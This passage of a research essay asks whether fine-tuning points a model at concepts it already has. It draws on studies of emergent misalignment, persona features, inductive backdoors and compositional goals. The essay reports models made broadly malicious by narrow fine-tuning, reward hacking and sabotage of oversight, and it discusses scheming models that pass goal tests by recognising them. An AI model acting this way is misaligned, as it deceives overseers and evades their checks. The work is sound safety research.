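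Testing a model on new problems of a certain kind is enough to measure how well it does on that kind. With 1,000 problems that played no part in training, the same reasoning gives a gap of at most 0.04, however large the update was. The compression bound is more useful for explaining why a model that learned from a small update can't have got its training score mainly by memorising answers during fine-tuning.

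### Why the bound doesn't settle the goal

The bound applies to new problems from the training distribution, but rival goals lead to different behaviour outside that distribution. For example, in CoinRun with the coin in its usual place, an agent that wants the coin and an agent that just moves right would get the same guarantee if their updates were equally long.

Zhu and colleagues also prove a version for a different distribution, but it requires scored examples from that distribution. When they tested each student on the other three areas, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the base model's accuracy in nine of twelve cases. The largest improvement was 25.9 points, for a student trained on maths and tested on general knowledge. These results are encouraging for skills. But developers can't collect scored examples of how a scheming model behaves once it believes training is over, unless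 they can convincingly fake that situation.

A small update may also leave the base model's existing tendencies in place. If pretraining has already produced a tendency to deceive, keeping it takes no bits. Restricting fine-tuning to 208 bits limits the number of models that could result, but all of them might have that tendency.

Skill at arithmetic isn't a goal, either. A scheming model and an honest one would both have reason to solve the maths problems in training, and the same 13 numbers might help both do so. To measure how many bits it takes to change a goal, researchers would need to find the smallest update that makes a model pursue something different across many kinds of task while keeping its abilities.

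## Experiments in which fine-tuning selects a concept the model already has

The closest thing to such a measurement comes from experiments on out-of-context reasoning, in which a fine-tuned model acts on something that its training examples imply but never state. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model Gemma 3 12B on several such tasks. In one, the option chosen in the examples was always the riskier of two, or always the safer, but was never labelled as such. The researchers then tested whether the model would describe itself as risky or cautious. In another, the examples gave distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities, and the model then had to give the city's real name. In a third, the examples gave inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, such as 3x + 2, and the model had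 to describe the function.

### An update that adds one vector

The LoRA updates had rank 64, so they could add vectors in up to 64 independent directions, depending on the text. Wang and colleagues recorded the vectors that single-layer updates added at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They compared every pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Almost every pair scored close to 1 or −1. This means an update added multiples of nearly the same vector whatever the text was about, so it worked much like a steering vector.

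A vector extracted from the update reproduced some of its effect on its own, but less reliably. Vectors trained directly, without LoRA, did at least as well as LoRA on all three tasks. For the cautious version of the first task, the words the extracted vector promoted most included "cautious", "lowering" and a Chinese word for "reduce". The vectors for the other tasks had no such readable meaning.

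Wang and colleagues hypothesise that the base model already represents the concept and uses it in many later computations, and that training finds a vector that activates it. This is close to the pointer view. The update stores very little, and the model's behaviour changes in many places because those computations already used the concept.

However, training usually didn't find the obvious vector, which is the model's activity on "London" minus its activity on the codename "City 12345". In early layers, adding this difference worked well for making the model treat the codename as London. But the learned vectors had very low cosine similarity to these differences, and training runs with different random seeds also produced vectors quite unlike each other. Different vectors therefore seem able to select the same concept. That could reduce the information needed to specify a pointer, because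 if one random vector in 1,024 has the right effect, ten bits are enough to pick a working one from a shared list. It also means that someone who compared a learned vector with a list of known concept directions might not recognise which concept it selects.

Fine-tuning also didn't always select the general concept. When Wang and colleagues let LoRA change every layer, the model learned the city and function examples but did very badly on the tests. They suspect that restricting the update to one layer prevents overfitting. If so, the larger updates fit the examples without using the general concept. In a fourth task, the model had to take risks only under a certain condition. Models trained with either LoRA or a steering vector learned to do this almost perfectly, but they couldn't report that their behaviour was conditional. Because neither method produced models that could report this,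 we can't tell from the result whether such a concept needs more than one vector.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended the result to two other behaviours. They trained one model to write insecure code and another to play a game in which it tries to get the other player to say a secret word, "ring" or "spring". They then asked the models about their behaviour, for example whether the code they write is secure. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour.

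| Update | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA of rank 32, all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| LoRA of rank 1, one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| One trained steering vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

A rank-1 update can only add multiples of one vector, so it had to resemble a steering vector. The more informative result is that such a small update was nearly enough. The vectors for risky choices and insecure code were almost unrelated, with cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19, and each had little effect on the test for the other behavior. So these updates didn't work by activating one shared concept such as "reporting on myself".

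### What it costs to stay narrow

Each of these tasks had one obvious concept to find. In a harder test, the examples fit a general concept but match a narrower one exactly. Jan Betley and co-authors discovered such a case by accident when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

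In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why models trained on harmful examples from one area learn to misbehave generally instead of only in that area. Experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict this broad effect. In the team's experiments, a model fine-tuned on about 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on roughly 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

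Adding good advice on other subjects didn't separate bad medical advice from general misalignment. The model became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad. With twelve good examples for each bad one, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. The team separated the two by penalising changes from the original model's predictions on non-medical questions, measured by KL divergence. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

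The team compared the narrow and general solutions using a single steering vector and LoRA updates of rank 1 and rank 32. The general solution reached a lower error on the medical training data with a smaller update. It also lost less accuracy when the researchers added random noise to the update. When they removed the penalty and kept training the narrow model, it turned into the broadly misaligned one.

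A general solution fits the medical examples better than one designed for them. One of the researchers suggested that this is because the narrow model needs an internal check for whether the topic is medical, and the check's mistakes add heavily to the training error. The usual training error for one answer is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that answer. Suppose the general model gives every bad answer a probability of 0.5, for an average error of 0.69. The narrow model gives 0.6 to 95% of them but fails to recognise the topic in the other 5% and gives those 0.001. Its average error is 0.95 × 0.51 + 0.05 × 6.91 = 0.83, which is worse, although it does better on 95% of the examples. The explanation remains a guess, and a reader objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, so such mistakes should be rare.

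The comparison supports one prediction of the pointer view. If "harmful" is a ready-made concept, then "harmful when the subject is medicine" needs the same pointer plus a condition, so it should take more information to specify. But the team measured the size of the update, which is different from its length in bits. A single steering vector could produce either behaviour, so the model could have learned the narrow solution, but training didn't produce it.

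The way the team made the data might have contributed, since they had GPT-4o write the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned. Another reader suggested that a model might learn a two-sentence instruction like this more easily than a longer one with a condition. That would still be a preference for a short description, but the preference might be weaker with data that people wrote for many different reasons.

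In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule, without adding a penalty, to see whether training could reach a better-behaved solution. They found no strong run that was better aligned in general and fit the narrow data equally well.

### Characters from the training data

If fine-tuning selects an existing concept, we should be able to find that concept in the original model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) looks for it in GPT-4o with a dictionary of 2.1 million features, built from the model's activity on pretraining text. The paper compares the model before and after fine-tuning on incorrect advice and takes the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. It then steers the model with each one and keeps the ten that control misalignment best.

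The strongest feature, called "toxic persona," responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. Its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study. In the data experiments, its activity rose when as little as 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model's answers did not yet show misalignment.

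But fine-tuning seems to have selected a mixture of features rather than a single one. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. The toxic persona feature led the model to recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase its factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did increase them. Models trained on obviously wrong advice also activated different features from models trained on subtly wrong advice, and no fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature.

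Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models. Of the 126 plausible candidate features they picked, 25 could make an aligned model misaligned when used for steering. Randomly chosen features that had also become more active during fine-tuning almost never did. Steering with the strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, led to misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. How much a feature's activity rose during fine-tuning did not predict how strongly steering with it caused misalignment.

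To find out where these features come from, Vetter and colleagues also ran a million web documents through the models. The features responded most to stories about villains, domination and manipulation, and sometimes just to a mocking tone. They then fine-tuned models on such documents. Text by human writers did not produce coherent misalignment, even when rearranged into questions and answers. Question-and-answer pairs that another model wrote on the same themes did produce it, with misaligned answers in up to 10.4% of cases, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents in the same model under the same settings.

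One interpretation Vetter and colleagues offer is that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the assistant's role, with synthetic data as "an efficient pointer rather than new content". This would explain why the villain stories had so little effect, since the model already had the concept of a villain and the stories didn't connect that concept to the assistant. However, the synthetic pairs differed from the human text in both style and format, and either difference might be responsible. The link to the web is also only a correlation, because the models' real pretraining data is not public and nobody removed the villain stories and trained again.

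A more basic limitation of both studies is that they describe the effects of fine-tuning using features from a pre-existing dictionary, so they could only find that existing features became more or less active. This method would have missed any new feature that fine-tuning created, even if the dictionary were otherwise reliable.

### Nineteenth-century birds and Israeli dishes

Fine-tuning can also select broad concepts unrelated to misbehaviour. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which it answered requests for a bird species with names used in the 19th century. The model then often behaved as though it were living then. It cited the electric telegraph as a major recent invention and said that the United States had 38 states.

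In another experiment, the researchers trained the model to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish, and it began to give partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. After training, features related to Israel in general were more active than before, but features for Israeli food were not. This is good evidence against the idea that training selects whichever concept describes the examples most closely.

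Betley and colleagues explain the bird result with Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a hypothesis given some data is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data under that hypothesis. If a modern assistant would give an old bird name one time in 100 and a 19th-century assistant would do so half the time, each example favours the 19th-century assistant by a factor of 50, or about 5.6 bits. Nine examples would then be enough to favour the 19th-century assistant even if it took 50 more bits to specify than the modern one, and all 208 examples would provide nearly 1,200 bits.

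The 19th-century assistant and one that is old-fashioned only about birds make the training examples equally likely, so even a million more examples of the same kind would provide no evidence for one over the other. The result depends on which was more probable before fine-tuning, and a difference of a few bits can decide it. Betley and colleagues suggest that the general version was more probable because GPT-4.1 has read many texts by 19th-century speakers and none by people who enter the 19th century only when asked about birds. They describe this as speculation after the fact and don't claim they can predict how models will generalise from a new dataset.

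Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply similar reasoning to AI assistants in general. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. For each training example, they ask what sort of character would respond that way. Someone who quietly inserts security holes into a customer's code is probably malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, the same answer shows only obedience, and training on it no longer produces broad misalignment, which is hard to explain if only the content of the answers matters.

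### Overlapping features and distance

Fine-tuning could also strengthen a broad concept by accident. Minegishi and co-authors (2026) explain emergent misalignment by the overlap between features in superposition. Vetter and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that data is more likely to cause misalignment if its features lie close to toxic ones. If training adds an amount a along one feature's direction, activity along a second feature's direction rises by a times the cosine similarity between the two directions. With a similarity of 0.3, strengthening "bad medical advice" by 10 units also strengthens "malicious" by 3, whether or not that helps with the training examples.

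On this account, a goal could get stronger just because it is represented similarly to something that training rewards, and the model hasn't selected malice as the best explanation of anything. The evidence from GPT-4o partly fits, since the directions of its ten misalignment features are much more similar to each other than those of random features are. This overlap might also explain why fine-tuning activated a mixture.

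The medical experiments fit the overlap account less well. If the general behaviour were only a side effect of overlapping features, it wouldn't need to improve performance in training, but the general solution had a lower training error than the narrow one, and training moved towards it as soon as the penalty was removed. In the Israeli example, overlap would probably raise the features for Israeli food at least as much as those for Israel, because they are closer to the content of the training examples. Overlap may well contribute to the spread of a behaviour, but it doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. The two accounts are also hard to separate completely, since features may be close together in a model because the concepts tend to occur together.

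Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object more directly to talk of evil personas. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the fine-tuning data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the further a prompt was from the data, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. These correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so individual prompts will be less predictable. For three of the four datasets, the nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to give evil answers, but this doesn't explain the result for insecure code.

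For comparison, Li and colleagues used a system prompt to tell the original models to act evil. This produced more evil answers than fine-tuning on insecure code. But distance from the insecure code data predicted those answers in some models and not in others, and in Gemma the relationship was strongly reversed. So fine-tuning doesn't have the same effect as telling a model to act evil.

Li and colleagues also tested whether misalignment always uses the same direction. Soligo and colleagues had reported that models fine-tuned on different datasets converge on a single direction, and *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* found a similar convergence in the weight updates. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the directions from medical and financial advice were alike (cosine similarity 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were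 not (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%.

The format of the data matters too. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code or code as advice, keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by about half on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that emergent misalignment depends on minor properties of the data. In its experiments, the length of the answers mostly explained why a few good examples seemed to remove a model's misalignment almost at once.

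These results are evidence against the idea that every harmful dataset points to a single "evil" concept. They are weaker evidence against the pointer view in general, because a network may have several related concepts, and the same added vector can have a large effect in one context and a small one in another. The maze agent's behaviour depended on where the cheese was, but no one concluded that it lacked a representation of cheese. Still, fine-tuning does not seem to turn a model into a different character in every context at once.

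The context of the training examples also affects how far a behaviour spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models, using two base models, four behaviours (such as mentioning goblins) and 15 system prompts, the instructions that come before a conversation. They measured narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. The further a prompt moved the model's activity from its default persona before training, the narrower the learned behaviour was, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. A behaviour therefore tends to spread more when the model learns it as the ordinary assistant than when it learns it while playing an unusual character.

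How far a behaviour spreads can depend on which layers fine-tuning changes, as well as on the concept involved. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that an unsafe persona spread more readily beyond its training subject when fine-tuning changed only early layers than when it changed later ones, whereas sycophancy spread about equally in both cases.

### Whether a persona is a goal

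Most of these experiments changed a model's traits, which may not be the same as changing its goals. Someone can be sarcastic without wanting anything in particular. A system with a goal should also choose different actions in different circumstances to reach the same result, but these tests mostly scored single answers. For example, after fine-tuning on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. That answer isn't evidence that the model would work towards a bank robbery if it had the chance.

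Risk-taking comes closer, because it can guide choices between very different options. The word game is closer still, since winning takes several turns and the right move depends on what the other player says. Bozoukov and colleagues scored whether the model could identify its secret word, but they didn't score whether a model with one added vector still played well. Testing that would be a fairly easy way to find out whether a single vector can point a model at an outcome.

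A persona can also include goals, which Marks and colleagues count among a character's traits, along with its beliefs and preferences. When they wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, using a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". Its later training seems very unlikely to have rewarded this, and Marks and colleagues think the model took the goal from well-known stories about AI. The researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal, so this is no evidence that the model was secretly pursuing one, but it shows how a model given a role can draw a goal for that role from what it has read.

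If goals come with characters, then a short pointer to a character could give a model many preferences at once, including some that training never touched. A developer would have to ask which characters, as well as which goals, fit the training examples. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only thing in the system with goals. If the underlying network had its own goals and acted out the Assistant only as a means to them, it would be scheming. The selected character would then describe the network's behaviour but not its goals, and we would learn little about those goals from a feature for the Assistant's personality.

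None of these studies tested what happens when the concept itself is edited. Subtracting the toxic persona feature from a fine-tuned model reduced its misalignment, so the behaviour depended on that feature, but subtracting a feature doesn't change what it represents.

### From small fine-tunes to long training

This evidence would matter less if long training worked differently from short fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a reason to suspect that it does. It examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow data and compared their activations with the original models' on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. An AI agent with access to the differences identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only talk to the models.

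The broad fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no such trace. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow data also removed most of the trace, though in some models it weakened what the model had learned. The paper's explanation is that every example in a narrow dataset shares the same subject, so a model can reduce its training error by representing that subject all the time. The same could be true of the constant vectors in Gemma 3 12B. Adding "risk" everywhere is an easy solution when every example calls for risk, but no constant vector will fit examples that call for thousands of different things.

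Small updates are also bound to favour selection to some extent. Betley and colleagues note that after only 208 examples and a LoRA update, the model probably has much the same representations as before. It couldn't have built a detailed concept of the 19th century from bird names, so to generalise at all, it had to use the one it already had. This applies even more strongly to TinyLoRA. These experiments are good evidence that a small update can point a model at an existing concept, but much weaker evidence about how often training would do this if it also had the capacity and time to build a new one.

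Some evidence comes from reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers, the model also became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than a complete example of a bad answer. The researchers concluded that misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Some of the trained models referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. But when the team trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, it showed more deception and sabotage of oversight, without the broad misalignment that bad advice had caused. More realistic training may select a narrower concept, or at least a different one.

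OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company accidentally rewarded metaphors about creatures while training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to responses without the personality. GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins more often than the model before it, because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. So even in large-scale reinforcement learning, a trait can spread beyond the persona in which it was rewarded. But a habit of mentioning goblins isn't really a goal, and OpenAI's explanation includes models learning from earlier models' outputs, which could spread a habit without any shared concept.

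Zhao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can improve a skill without changing the default persona. They trained a model on tasks where it could cheat, and penalised changes to how it responds under a reference persona. As with the medical advice, adding a penalty changed the result. Reward hacking fell from between 42% and 55% with ordinary training to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

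A more direct experiment would compare the narrow and general solutions at several points in a long reinforcement learning run on varied tasks. If the general solution remained easier to learn throughout, selecting existing concepts would probably matter in ordinary training too. If its advantage shrank as training continued, that would suggest the model was forming its own, more specific representations of what training rewards.

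## How many goals a finite vocabulary can express

The fine-tuning experiments give some support to the idea that training selects concepts a model already has. The argument from there to the vocabulary bound has four steps:

1. A network stores every learned goal as a pointer.
2. A pointer can pick out only concepts in the network's vocabulary.
3. The vocabulary is finite.
4. The network's possible goals therefore form a finite list, and someone with a complete feature dictionary could search it.

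The evidence for the first premise is mixed, and a single standalone specification would refute it. The third premise holds because a finite network can't store infinitely many concepts. But the conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true, since a goal might combine several concepts, just as English can form unlimited sentences from a finite dictionary. Hubinger's example of a pointer by description, "whatever Bob the head of the company says", uses only familiar concepts but wouldn't appear in a list of single concepts.

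The conclusion follows only if we also assume that each goal points at exactly one concept and applies a fixed rule to it, such as "more is better". Without this assumption, the argument shows only that a network can express all its goals in terms of concepts it has, which is a much weaker limit. An agent with no concept of a coin could still pursue things that are yellow, round and flat, so a missing concept rules out a goal only if the agent's other concepts can't approximate the missing one.

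A network with a trillion 16-bit weights has at most 2^(16 trillion) settings, so it has a finite number of possible goals however it stores them. Knowing that the list is finite is therefore also uninformative. A bound is useful only if it leaves few enough goals for someone to check.

### Pairs, triples and conditions

The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues built has 33,554,432 (2²⁵) entries. If we assume for now that these entries are the model's whole vocabulary, a pointer to one of them takes 25 bits. About 65% of the entries never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, but leaving those out would save only 1.5 bits per pointer.

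If N is the number of entries, there are N(N − 1)/2 unordered pairs, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴, and picking one takes 49 bits. There are about 6.3 × 10²¹ unordered triples, and picking one takes about 72 bits. These figures are slightly lower than the 50 and 75 bits needed when order matters.

These figures cover only which concepts a goal uses, not their order. A goal of the form "A if B, otherwise C" depends on the order, so it takes the full 75 bits. Specifying whether the goal is for more or less of something adds one bit per concept. Sixteen possible time horizons, from "in the next minute" to "forever", would add four bits. Specifying "for me" adds at least one more and can matter a great deal. Two copies of an agent whose goal is for coins to exist can work together, while two copies whose goal is to have coins for themselves may compete, although both goals point at the same concept of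 a coin.

Logical combinations grow even faster. In *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) trained an agent on two tasks in a small world with four rooms. One task was to reach either top room, and the other was to reach either left room. The agent could then carry out any combination of these tasks using "and", "or" and "not", with no further training. For example, when given "neither top nor left", it went to the bottom-right room, which neither task had rewarded. This worked because the agent had learned to reach every room, including those its current task didn't reward.

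Two yes-or-no concepts can distinguish four kinds of outcome, and a goal can accept or reject each kind, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible goals. With K concepts there are 2^(2^K), which is already more than four billion for K = 5. In the four-room world, 16 is the maximum, because any longer formula describes one of the same 16 goals. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that each task in this setting corresponds to one set of rewarded end states. They also show that, for each end state, the agent needs to learn only the value of heading there when the task rewards it and the value when the task doesn't. The agent can then pursue a new goal without further learning, given the set of end states that goal rewards.

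Their proof assumes that actions have predictable results. They give an example with random results in which every set of end states might need its own best strategy, so the number of strategies could grow exponentially with the number of end states. Nangue Tasse and colleagues nevertheless found that combined strategies stayed very close to optimal in their own tests with random results. In both papers, the researchers chose which goals to combine. The results show that an agent can pursue a combination with little extra computation once it has mastered the parts, but they aren't evidence that training would give an agent a combined goal.

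A finite vocabulary can express only finitely many different goals if its concepts are combined only with "and", "or" and "not", but it can express infinitely many if goals can also include numbers or sequences. "Collect exactly n coins" is a different goal for every n, and "a coin, then a gem, then a coin" can be extended indefinitely. With numbers or sequences allowed, the number of possible goals is finite only if the length of each goal is also limited.

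Limiting the size of an update might impose such a cap, at least on the goals the update adds. But TinyLoRA's 208 bits would be enough to specify any nine entries from the dictionary, so even a cap that is very tight by fine-tuning standards would leave far too many goals to list.

### Why goals might be combinations

Whether learned goals combine concepts is an empirical question, and most of the relevant evidence is about people. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, argue that human goals mostly concern abstract states, because the details rarely matter. A hungry person can eat almost any food, almost anywhere. Goals also break down into sub-goals and relations between them. Cooking requires ingredients, for instance, but the cook can buy them in any order.

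Short programs can represent such goals. In *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017) build desires by joining simple goals with "and", "or" and "then". For example, a person might want either coffee and milk or just tea, and then a scone. There are three ways to satisfy this desire, since the coffee and milk can come in either order. The researchers showed 33 people the paths an agent took between three places and asked how likely the agent was to have each of several desires. A model that inferred these programs from the paths, and penalized long programs, closely matched people's ratings (a correlation of 0.92).

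One path went to place A and then to place C. The goals "A then C", "A and C in any order" and "A or B, then C" all explain it, but both the model and the participants preferred "A then C". An agent that wanted A and C in any order would have had two equally good routes and taken this one only half the time, so the path is twice as likely if the goal is "A then C". When the agent took the same path twice, participants became more confident that the order mattered. Three places and three connecting words could therefore express rival goals that a single observation couldn't rule out.

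That experiment concerns how people interpret the goals of others. For *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) had people invent their own goals by making up games with scoring systems in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys. In one game, the player had to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. The researchers translated the 98 games into programs by hand. The five most common structures in these programs, such as an agent holding some object, accounted for 47.5% of all uses, but 63 of the 126 structures appeared only once.

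A list of the structures in the first half of these games would probably have left out many of those in the second half, even though the room contained only ordinary objects. But the task favoured goals that are easy to write as programs, because participants had to provide scoring rules. Davidson and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program.

Neural networks may not store goals like this, but combining existing concepts still saves space, just as pointing to a single one does. If a network already has the concepts "honest", "report" and "safety", a goal about honest safety reports needs only three pointers and some way of joining them, which should take much less space than a new concept. The experiments on bad medical advice suggest that training may seldom add a condition when a general concept fits the data just as well. That would make long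 combinations rarer, but not impossible.

### Weighted mixtures

A network's goal could also combine two concepts with different weights. If its score is w₁c₁ + w₂c₂, where c₁ and c₂ measure coins and gems, then each choice of weights may give a different goal. But Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that multiplying all of an agent's rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which behaviour is best. Weights of 1 and 2 therefore give the same goal as weights of 10 and 20.

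The ratio between the weights does matter, and it can take any value. An agent that values a gem at 2 coins will act differently from one that values it at 2.1, but only when offered a trade between those rates, such as one gem for 2.05 coins. So the number of goals that two concepts can express depends on how finely we distinguish the ratios. With 256 different ratios, a weighted pair takes 57 bits instead of 49. Each further bit of precision doubles the number of goals, and there is no natural limit to the precision.

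Mixtures of this kind are normal inside a network. A feature dictionary, for example, represents the network's activity as weighted sums of features. The dictionary built by Templeton and colleagues uses fewer than 300 entries on an average token. Choosing 300 entries takes about 5,459 bits, and giving each a strength with 8 bits of precision takes another 2,400. A goal this detailed would still take up a negligible part of a large model. We have no evidence that goals are so elaborate, although fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice did seem to select a mixture of features. Someone who checked each of those features separately could have missed what the mixture did.

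### Ruling out every shorter rival

The number of possible goals matters because training has to rule out the wrong ones. Hubinger and colleagues mention exponential difficulty when discussing adversarial training, the practice of choosing environments that expose unintended goals. For this to work, each rival goal that training reaches more easily than the training objective needs some situation where the two call for different behavior and the network does better by following the objective. They expect this to be very difficult for a very complicated objective, though not impossible.

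The calculation changes if we measure a goal's length given the world model. Suppose again that honesty takes a million bits to define from scratch, so up to 2^1,000,000 shorter strings could encode rivals. If the model already has the concept and a pointer to it takes 25 bits, there are only about 34 million single-concept goals of the same length. The difficulty still grows exponentially, but with the number of concepts in the goal rather than the complexity of each one. Already having the concepts therefore helps less if the intended goal combines several of them. "Be honest, unless that would help someone cause serious harm" needs at least three concepts, so all the pairs and triples of concepts are potential rivals of similar length.

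A machine could go through 34 million candidates. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes an explanation of a feature, tests it on new text and revises it, for about $0.006 per feature. Explaining the whole dictionary would cost about $200,000 at that price, and at most $4.4 million with the most capable models. Simpler descriptions cost even less, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) estimates that describing every feature in a dictionary for the small model GPT-2 would cost about $65. Testing whether a model pursues something would presumably cost more than explaining features, because it would involve running the model in suitable situations.

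Even at $0.006 each, checking every pair would cost $3.4 trillion, which is unaffordable. If the price fell by a factor of a thousand, checking every pair would cost $3.4 billion, which a government could afford, but checking every triple would still cost $38 quadrillion. Researchers could save money by choosing, say, 1,000 worrying concepts and checking only the 499,500 pairs among them. But they could miss harmful goals made from two harmless concepts, such as "smile" and "permanent", which are unlikely to be on the list.

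### Why 25 tests are not enough

Checking rivals one at a time is the slowest way to identify a goal. An ideal yes-or-no test would rule out half of the remaining candidates, so 25 tests would be enough to find one goal among 34 million. Pairs would take 49 tests and triples 73. But the first test would need a choice between two options, one satisfying about 17 million of the goals and the other satisfying the rest, and it is hard to imagine such a choice.

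Something similar is possible in theory if the tester has complete control over the environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a person who gives each of a set of states an unknown value between −1 and 1. In each state, the person can either stay or move to a reference state worth zero. The tester adds a known bonus or penalty to each state and sees whether the person stays or moves. Each choice halves the range in which that state's value could lie, and a single demonstration shows the person's choice in every state. Ten demonstrations are therefore enough to find all the values to within a thousandth, however many states there are. But the method requires changing values by exact amounts, and nobody knows how to do that to the value a language model puts on, for example, honesty.

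Ordinary training can also rule out many rivals at once. In the red-door example, one maze with a blue door and some red objects that aren't doors would count against every goal that involves reaching red things. Suppose each of M rivals leads to the wrong action on at least 1% of training problems. The chance that a given rival gets all n random problems right is at most 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that any of them does is at most M × 0.99ⁿ. For 34 million rivals, this bound falls below 5% after about 2,000 problems.

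The table compares these ways of ruling out rivals.

| Concepts in each rival | Number of rivals | Cost at $0.006 each | Ideal yes-or-no tests | Random training problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 34 million | $200,000 | 25 | 2,000 |
| Two | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | $3.4 trillion | 49 | 3,700 |
| Three | 6.3 × 10²¹ | $38 quintillion | 73 | 5,300 |

The last column assumes that training rejects any goal that leads to a mistake, which real training doesn't guarantee. Even so, the number of rival goals seems to matter less than the remark about exponential difficulty suggests. Going from single concepts to triples multiplies the rivals by almost 200 trillion but less than triples the number of problems needed.

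How often the rivals disagree with the intended goal matters much more. If a rival leads to a mistake on only one problem in a million, the same calculation gives a requirement of about 20 million problems, even for single concepts. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity experimental, because a better choice of environments could remove it. They contrast it with differences that no environment could reveal, such as the units of the reward, which don't matter for behaviour. But a developer has to think of the right environment first, as with moving the coin in CoinRun.

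Rare disagreements also make deliberate tests less informative. A test gives a full bit of information only if half the candidate goals would lead to one action and half to another. If just one in a million would lead to a different action, the expected information is about 0.00002 bits, and getting 25 bits would take more than a million such tests. Random mistakes by the model matter much less. If it gave the answer that fits its goal 90% of the time, an otherwise ideal test would still provide about half a bit, so around 50 tests could be enough.

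The proofs by Amin and his co-authors assume that an agent does whatever is best by its own values in each environment the tester sets up. A scheming model that recognised the tests could instead give the same answers as an honest one. Even well-chosen tests would then fail to distinguish the two, and 25 of them would provide no more information than one.

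## Whether a feature dictionary lists the model's concepts

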